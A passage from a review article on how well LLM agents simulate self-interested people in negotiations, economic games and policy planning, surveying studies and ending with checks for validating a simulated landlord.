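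The programs show that the rules allow agreement and that one party must be willing to concede first. They don't fully answer the objection, because Andric set how often they concede and they have no revenue at stake. The scenarios don't assign a payoff to each outcome, so it isn't possible to calculate whether a bank would do better by settling or by leaving the decision to the authority.

The lack of variation is a better reason to doubt the simulations. According to figures Andric cites, real negotiations over American regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time. If all 15 runs fail, the true failure rate is unlikely to be below 80%. Pooling all 135 runs with reasoning raises that lower limit to 97%. With the ledger, Gemini had the opposite problem and compromised almost every time. GPT-5.2 with the ledger came closest to the human figure, with 5 and 7 agreements out of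 15 in the two banking scenarios, though this may be a coincidence.

So models don't always compromise. But an agent that never settles isn't necessarily defending its interests well. Agents that almost always failed to reach agreement often succeeded when given a private notebook, although the parties, their objectives and their red lines stayed the same. In the invented example, a landlord who rejected every offer would mislead the planner in the other direction, by making a workable policy look hopeless.

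Andric expects base models to produce more realistic endings, which would be consistent with their better predictions of how people behave in repeated games. However, base models rarely keep to the format these negotiations require.

### When giving way is the selfish choice

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, used a game in which 36 agents each choose red or blue, and half prefer each colour. If everyone settles on the same colour within 50 rounds, agents who preferred it get £0.20 and the others get £0.15; otherwise nobody gets anything. Agents see only the choices of the agents they are connected to.

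A selfish agent should often give up its preferred colour here. Suppose it thinks that giving way would lead to agreement with probability r, and that holding out would lead to agreement on its own colour with probability q and otherwise to nothing. Giving way is better if

0.15r > 0.20q

If r is 80%, holding out benefits an agent only when q is above 60%. Compromising in this game is therefore not evidence that an agent cares about fairness.

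Six older open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). People in comparable experiments succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, a much newer model from OpenAI, succeeded in 129 of 180 games (71%), although Jones and colleagues tested it in fewer conditions. It was less likely than the open models to keep its own colour when most of its neighbours had chosen the other one.

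The way agents were connected also affected the results. In a network of nine tightly knit groups of four, ChatGPT never reached consensus without messages. The open models did best when their messages reached the whole network. Under that condition, Mistral Large and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat people.

Language models can fail to agree even when their interests don't conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number when no agent had a preference about it. Agreement was unreliable and was harder in larger groups, mostly because the agents ran out of time or stopped converging. When simulated stakeholders fail to agree, the cause may therefore be poor coordination as much as conflicting interests.

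### Telling the parties to cooperate

Researchers can make agreement more likely by explicitly telling models to cooperate. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, compared role-play negotiations with and without such an instruction. Without it, the success rate was 50–80% lower than with it, and 50–60% lower than people's in earlier studies. Describing the agents as agreeable had only a marginal effect. Jiang and Akçakır conclude that models need explicit instructions to approximate human negotiation.

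That may be good advice for an agent that has to close deals, but in a stakeholder simulation it can mean that the prompt determines the result. If the planner tells the simulated landlord to cooperate and it then accepts the rent cap, the planner has learned very little about landlords.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how much such instructions matter. In its test, six parties negotiated five issues in a project such as a new airport. Each party had secret scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum score it would accept. Of the 720 possible deals, about 55 were acceptable to enough parties, including the project's proposer and its funder.

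In the standard version, the prompt told every agent to accommodate the others and to prefer any acceptable deal to none. In another version, it told one or more greedy agents to maximise their own score while still aiming for agreement. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that greedy agents could change the behaviour of the compromising agents, which sometimes rewarded the greedy agents' demands. This is weak evidence that models are naturally inclined to give in, because the researchers had told the other agents to compromise.

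With the same parties and scores, GPT-4, the best model in the test, reached a deal between 15% and 81% of the time, depending on which reasoning steps the prompt included. Removing the step that asked agents to infer the others' preferences lowered the best result from 81% to 60%. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the result fits what Andric found with the ledger.

One agent's influence can also make another fairer. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents negotiate who should get scarce hospital resources. One agent could draw on texts about an ethical theory. In some runs, the other agent's prompt or documents biased it towards certain demographic groups regardless of medical need. Over three rounds, the first agent moderated the biased one but did not fully convert it. This effect would be welcome in a tool that helps a hospital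 decide, but in a simulation it could make a prejudiced official seem easier to persuade than a real one would be.

### Public-goods simulations: the right direction, an uncertain size

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked whether simulations could show policymakers how to encourage cooperation. They had GPT-4o mini, now an old model, play public goods games and compared its contributions with those of people in earlier experiments. In a typical game, four players each have $20 and get back 40 cents of each dollar they contribute.

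| Change to the game | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Calling it the "Teamwork Game" instead of the "Taxation Game" | 60% of the endowment instead of 40% | Above 60% instead of below 40% |
| Letting players see each other's contributions | 6 points more | About 60% instead of 35%, or 25 points more |
| Giving a player $80 when others have less, instead of $80 each | Richest player gives less | Richest player gives 44% instead of 63% |

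Each change moved the model's contributions in the same direction as people's, but often by too much. In another invented example, a city asks 1,000 households with $20 each to contribute to a park. The simulation predicts that making contributions public would raise an extra $5,000, but at the human rate it would raise only $1,200. If publishing the names costs $3,000, a city relying on the simulation would expect to gain $2,000 and would instead lose $1,800.

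The 25-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only five games with visible contributions and five without. The reported test implies a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, so the true effect could be as small as the 6 points found in humans. The exaggeration is clearer when the game's name changes. In a version with five rounds, players of the "Teamwork Game" contributed 75% in the first round and those of the "Taxation Game" 30%. This 45-point gap is more than twice the human one, although it narrowed to 10 points by the last round.

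Descriptions of these experiments may have been in the model's training data. To check whether this explained the results, Sreedhar and colleagues used sentences from research on a different game, some about unity and others about personal profit. The model contributed about 65% after sentences about unity and 30% after sentences about profit, again in the expected direction. This makes simple recall of one experiment less likely, though a sentence about wanting to profit is also a fairly direct hint to contribute less.

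The researchers then simulated two everyday situations. In the first, students faced deadlines under a lenient, medium or harsh policy on late work. No student proposed cheating when everyone shared one room with the professor. Some students proposed it after the researchers added a separate room for them, most often under the harsh policy with a heavy workload. In the second, a shopper decided whether to return a trolley. Telling the model that the shopper had a child made little difference until the prompt specified the child was five months old.

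In both cases, the simulated people behaved too well until the researchers changed the set-up. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that simulations would be less valuable if researchers had to adjust each one to produce the behaviour they already expected. The researchers knew that students cheat and that parents of small children leave trolleys behind. A policymaker testing a new rule may not know how people will try to get round it, and so may not notice when the simulation omits that behaviour.

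## How to represent self-interested people more faithfully

A researcher who adjusts a simulation until its students cheat is informally using knowledge of real students. Several methods set how selfish the simulated people are more systematically, using human data or economic theory.

### Mixing personas to match a crowd

Models given one-line personas played the purely selfish or purely fair dictator almost perfectly, but a real group contains a mixture of motives. Horton and colleagues therefore looked for the mixture of personas that best reproduces the choices of a human group.

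For each persona, they listed how often it chose the "Left" allocation in each of six dictator games. GPT-4o agents who cared only about the total payoff chose Left in just one game, so their list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The list for the human participants is (0.52, 0.67, 0.27, 1, 0.78, 0.68). If v is a persona's list and w is its share of the crowd, the best shares minimise

‖w_selfish v_selfish + w_total v_total + w_fair v_fair − v_people‖²

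This is the sum of the squared gaps between the crowd and the people. The shares must add up to 1, and none can be negative. For GPT-4o, the best crowd is 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% fair.

Horton and colleagues then drew 100 agents per model in these proportions and gave them new two-stage games, in which the first player either accepts a given division or lets the second player choose between two others. Across four models, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with them, so the typical miss (the square root of that error) fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. That is a large improvement, but the predictions are still rough. If between 20% and 80% of people chose Left in every game, always guessing 50% would never miss by more than 30 points.

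The best crowds for Claude, DeepSeek and Llama contain no fair agents, but some of the human participants may still have cared about fairness. The shares compensate for how a model's three personas behave in those six games, so they can guide the use of that model but don't measure people's motives.

A fitted crowd can also be right on average even if none of its members behaves like a real person. Suppose every landlord in a city agrees to 47% of requests for a small concession, depending on the circumstances. A crowd in which 47% of agents always agree and 53% always refuse has the same average. But if a tenant makes three separate requests, 47% of the simulated landlords agree to all three, compared with about 10% of the real ones (0.47³). The crowd would be good enough to forecast a single vote but would mislead in a negotiation, where the same landlord responds repeatedly.

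### Finding personas that work in a new game

A persona can fit the data for the wrong reason. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a $20 dictator game in which people offer between $6 and $9. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" would match these offers, even if the researcher fitted it to half the participants and tested it on the rest. But it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both games.

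One proposed method is to write candidate personas from a theory of the behaviour in question, fit a mixture of them to data from one game, and test that mixture on data from a related game. The mixture would be applied to a situation with no human data only if it beats the plain model in both games.

Manning and Horton's main test is a game of strategic reasoning. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one shekel less than the other player. Someone who expects a request of 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton fitted a mixture of GPT-4o personas with different depths of reasoning to fewer than 200 human decisions. In four new games, the mixture cut prediction error by 53–73% compared with GPT-4o without a persona. Personas based on historical figures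 or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes fitted one version of the game but failed on others.

The researchers then defined a family of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the fitted agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the plain model did, and 1.38 times as much as the game-theoretic equilibrium. Because the sample was random, the result should hold for the whole family, though not outside it.

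How many steps ahead people think is separate from how much they care about other people's money. Manning and Horton report that their approach also reduced error in games about dividing money. Their prompts for these games included numerical weights for the player's own payoff and dislike of inequality. The method requires no retraining, but it needs human data from at least two related situations, which a city testing a new kind of rent rule may not have. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which provides software for such simulations, so independent replication would be valuable.

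### Giving agents a real person's social preferences

*Social value orientation* (SVO) measures how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. In the standard test, a person answers six questions, each offering nine ways to allocate points between themselves and a stranger. The score is an angle:

SVO = arctan[(average points for the other − 50) ÷ (average points for oneself − 50)]

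The test classes people who score between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists and those between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative. Altruists score higher, and competitive people, who will give up points to keep the other person behind, score lower. Someone who always takes the most for themselves averages 92.5 points. One question gives that person 85 points whatever they choose, so their score depends on how much they give the stranger on that question, and ranges from about −8° to 8°. Someone who always picks the most equal split scores about 37°.

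*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) puts real people's answers to this test into the prompt. Each prompt contains one person's six choices, the resulting angle and its label, and an instruction to act accordingly. The researchers used 56 different profiles and weighted the results by how common each was among the participants.

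They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, in the *centipede game*. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. Whoever ends it gets 75% of a pot that grows every turn, and the other player gets the rest. The first player can take 30 points and leave 10, or pass and let the second player take 60 and leave 20. If nobody ends the game in six turns, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. In theory, if both players are selfish and expect each other to be selfish, the first player would end the game on the first turn in both versions.

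Adding the profiles brought the models closer to the human participants. The average gap in the probability of ending the game fell from 46 to 28 percentage points in the version with the equal ending, and from 32 to 24 points in the version with the zero ending. Agents with more prosocial profiles were generally less likely to end the game, except on the last turn before the zero ending, where passing would leave both players with nothing. The models were therefore not simply treating "prosocial" as an instruction to pass.

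The remaining errors are large. In the version with the zero ending, a player who tossed a coin every turn would have come closer to the human choices than six of the eight models did. GPT-5.4 Mini matched the human choices best in the other version, although its success rate on a comprehension test was below 23% and it got one of the questions wrong almost every time. It may have done so without fully understanding the rules, which is a reason not to trust it in a new game. The comparison also uses the whole group's choices, so it doesn't show whether a profile predicts the choices of the person it describes.

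Saponara and colleagues also gave the SVO test to the models themselves. Reversing the order of the options changed the scores, and GPT-5.4 went from individualist to prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. A model's score also didn't explain how it played the centipede game by default. A model can apparently use a description of someone's preferences without having stable preferences of its own.

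For a housing simulation, adding six questions to a survey of landlords would cost little. The answers might not help, though, because dividing points with a stranger is quite different from setting a tenant's rent.

### Training a model on a formula for selfishness

Lu and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They wanted two versions of GPT-4o, one that follows the preferences of *homo economicus*, who maximises their own expected payoff, and another that follows those of *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The second idea comes from Kant's ethics. If κ (kappa) is the weight on the moral question, then

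U = (1 − κ) × (own payoff given what others are likely to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

With κ = 0, this is pure self-interest. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for the moral version.

Their training material came from prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. One example has payoffs of T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. Other players are assumed to behave like the participants in an earlier human experiment, where 33% cooperated when moving first, 28% cooperated after the other player cooperated and 11% cooperated after a defection. The table compares two strategies for a player who is equally likely to move first or second. Both cooperate when moving first and defect after a defection.

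| Response to cooperation | Expected own payoff | Payoff if both players do this | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Defect | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |

*Homo economicus* considers only the first column and defects, while *homo moralis* considers the last and cooperates. Lu and colleagues generated 400 such problems for each type, worked out the best strategy and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the written solutions. They tested both versions on three games, including a trust game in which the second player either returns money or keeps it all. The percentages are averages over six sets of payoffs per game.

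| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Return cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Return money in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Propose an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

The selfish version learned to exploit a cooperative partner, which prompting alone had not achieved. When Lu and colleagues described GPT-4o as purely self-interested in the prompt, it still cooperated at a high rate. GPT-4o had followed a selfish persona in Horton's games, but there it only had to compare two amounts.

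The lesson transferred poorly to the other games. A selfish player in the trust game would always keep the money, yet the selfish version returned it more often than people did. It also refused every offer of 15 points in the ultimatum game, although refusing left it with only 10.

The selfish version made equal offers because it predicted that responders would accept an unequal split only 41% of the time on average. Given its prediction for each game, an equal split was the most profitable offer. But people accepted 91% of unequal splits, and at their actual rates the unequal offer would have earned more with all six sets of payoffs. Training had changed the model's goal without making its predictions about people accurate.

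Mixing the two versions wouldn't solve the problem. A group with about 35% moral agents would return cooperation as often as people do, but nearly all of them would cooperate when moving first, compared with 30% of people. Relying on a single summary number can hide a mismatch like this. For example, the estimated dislike of being ahead (b in Fehr and Schmidt's formula) fell from 0.61 to 0.22 after selfish training, close to the human estimate of 0.24.

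Lu and colleagues also found effects outside games. The selfish version became less willing to buy a self-driving car that might sacrifice its passengers when those passengers included family, while the moral version's answers stayed the same. In a simulated market with two sellers, the selfish version charged the competitive price when the prompt emphasised competition and a moderately higher one when the prompt encouraged collusion. However, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, reports that the selfish version settled at the monopoly price when told not to undermine profits, so the size of the effect on prices is uncertain.

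The training examples cost little because a computer can generate them from the formula without participants. But the researcher needs permission to fine-tune the model and has to repeat the work when its developer replaces it. The formula also specifies how a selfish person should choose, which may differ from how selfish people actually choose.

### Grounding roles in documents

Organisations often publish what they want. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, used party manifestos to simulate the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The parties were the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

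The researchers split each manifesto into short passages and had a model turn them into questions with two answers, one defending the party's position and the other opposing it or refusing to commit. They fine-tuned a separate version of Gemma 3 for each party to prefer the partisan answer. Before each turn in the talks, a search program found up to five relevant passages and added them to the agent's prompt as limits on what it could concede. N-VA's model also acted as the broker and drafted the agreement over four rounds. In early tests, an ordinary model in that role had favoured the moderate parties.

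Across three simulations of 22 policy areas, 9.9% of the provisions had a full equivalent in the real coalition agreement, 35.9% had a partial one, and 54.2% had none. The match was best in education, where 75% of provisions corresponded at least partly, and worst in finance, where 28% did. Many of the mismatches were invented details, such as a target of 1.15% of national income for education.

The method's main advantage is that a reader can trace provisions to their source. Another model classified 28.9% of provisions as having no basis in any manifesto. A quarter of the provisions invented during the debate at least partly matched the real agreement, compared with 53% of those carried over intact from a manifesto. A researcher can therefore discard the least reliable provisions before knowing how the real talks ended.

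It is less clear whether the simulated bargaining added anything. The three parties did govern together, so promises copied at random from their manifestos would also have matched part of their actual agreement. Van Mulders and colleagues took their list of policy areas from that agreement, which had been public for years when Google trained Gemma 3. They didn't compare their agents with agents that had only a prompt, or check the automatic labels against labels from human experts, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning made the simulated parties more realistic.

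A manifesto also records what a party promises voters and leaves out the concessions it will make in private. A landlords' association might tell a public consultation that any rent cap would be a disaster, yet still accept one that came with a subsidy. Such documents can give a simulated landlord the right demands, but finding out which demands are negotiable requires interviews or records of past deals.

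### Using a base model

Base models predict people's choices in repeated games better than aligned models do, so they are worth trying for simulating conflict. A researcher could write a transcript of a rent negotiation that stops just before the landlord's decision, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "accept" and "refuse".

Using a base model means giving up much of the control that makes aligned models convenient. The researcher can't simply tell it to be selfish, and over a long negotiation it may start writing the other side's lines.

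A hybrid might avoid some of these problems. An aligned model could write the parties' messages, and a base model could read the transcript and estimate whether each party would accept. This would keep the dialogue orderly, and the aligned model, which is more likely to idealise the decision, would not make it. However, the aligned model's polite messages might still influence the prediction. Lu and colleagues mention an alternative, Centaur, a model fine-tuned on a large collection of human choices to imitate people.

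### What emergency planners found useful

Policymakers may not need an accurate forecast to benefit from a simulation. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked with a university's emergency-preparedness team for 16 months. (This is not the Li who led the study of egoists and altruists in a simulated city.)

Their first simulation had 100 agents spreading rumours online during an emergency. The planners thought the subject important but didn't trust the results, because they couldn't compare them with real private messages. The researchers switched to simulating the evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which the planners could watch. In the final version, GPT-4.1 made decisions and wrote messages for about 13,000 agents, while fixed rules controlled how they walked.

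Mistakes in the early versions were useful. When the planners saw every agent move at the same speed, one asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that students would look for their families, which nobody had mentioned in the first interviews. At the real ceremony, relatives and friends made up more than half of the crowd, and the worst congestion formed near their seats.

The planners began to trust the simulation of emergencies after it reproduced the roughly 20 minutes that an ordinary exit takes. They used recordings to train volunteers and tested possible changes. In the simulation, moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an exit in the north-west corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The university began reviewing whether the exit was feasible. The planners adopted two other proposals: training volunteers to guide distant groups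 as well as nearby ones, and using different procedures for different emergencies.

Li and colleagues did not test whether these changes make anyone safer and never observed a real emergency. They worked closely with a single team, which may have made its members more receptive. They expect the approach to work best where an ordinary version of the event happens regularly, the people using the simulation can make changes, and the results are practical quantities such as waiting times.

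Most people in an evacuation also want the same thing, so the study provides little evidence about conflicts of interest. A housing department could still use the method, first simulating ordinary lease renewals, then showing landlords and tenants the conversations and asking what is missing before introducing a new rent cap.

### Exploring options without a forecast

Horton and colleagues compare simulations to the toy models that economists use to think through a problem. A researcher can run a simulation as a cheap pilot to find confusing questions or promising effects before recruiting people. On this view, researchers can use simulations to decide what to investigate, but they still need evidence from people to confirm what they find.

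Forecasting how many landlords will evict their tenants requires the right proportion of selfish landlords, but exploring whether a rent cap leaves eviction profitable requires only one agent that looks for the most profitable response. For this kind of exploration, an agent with exaggerated self-interest may be more useful than a realistic population.

But a simulation can explore only the behaviour its agents produce, and fluent dialogue may make an omission harder to notice. The planner can reduce this risk by explicitly telling one agent to maximise its income and asking experienced landlords what is missing. The planner should then report eviction as a possibility, without a percentage.

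### Checking a simulated stakeholder

The following checks would suit a researcher who does want to make predictions. They use the example of a simulated landlord who has to accept or refuse a rent cap.

1. Measure the default. Run the landlord without a stated motive at least 100 times and keep the whole distribution of answers. With 100 runs, a share near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and with ten runs by about 31. Ask the model questions about the rules as well, since a misunderstanding can look like generosity.

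2. Test the instruction in both directions. Tell the landlord to care only about rental income, then only about the tenant's costs. The answers should move in opposite directions from the default, unless the default is already at one extreme. If they move the wrong way, as with the "cooperative" suspects in the police story, the prompt probably has a second meaning.

3. Vary the wording. Horton and colleagues tested their question about the price of snow shovels in ten other languages, with ten alternative wordings, and with ten versions designed to upset the pattern. Personas on the left never judged price rises to be fairer than those on the right did. In translation, however, "liberal" agents were more tolerant of price rises than "moderate" ones, so even a robust pattern can change in its details. Reversing the order of the options is another easy test.

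4. Vary the payoffs in two ways. Multiplying every amount by the same number shouldn't change a selfish landlord's choice, but changing which option pays more should. GPT-4o passed the first test in Lu and colleagues' experiment, where raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made no difference. It did badly on the second kind of test. When the cost of returning cooperation fell from 45 points to 5, the share of people who did so rose from 15% to 50%, while GPT-4o's share was at least 90% throughout.

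5. Compare models. Repeat the simulation with a model from another developer and, where possible, with the base version of the same model. If different models play different parties, swap them between roles.

6. Validate on human decisions that played no part in building the simulation. These should come from a different situation, not just from different people in the same one. The researcher could fit the landlords to responses to an earlier rent rule and then predict responses to a later one. The prediction should beat the model without a persona and also a coin toss, which several of Saponara's models failed to do.

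A model may recognise a famous game and give the expected answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend drawing tests from a very large set of payoffs and wordings. They also propose repeating the tests whenever the model, the prompt, the tools or the area of use changes. For a simulation run on a commercial chatbot, that could mean retesting the simulated landlord every few months.
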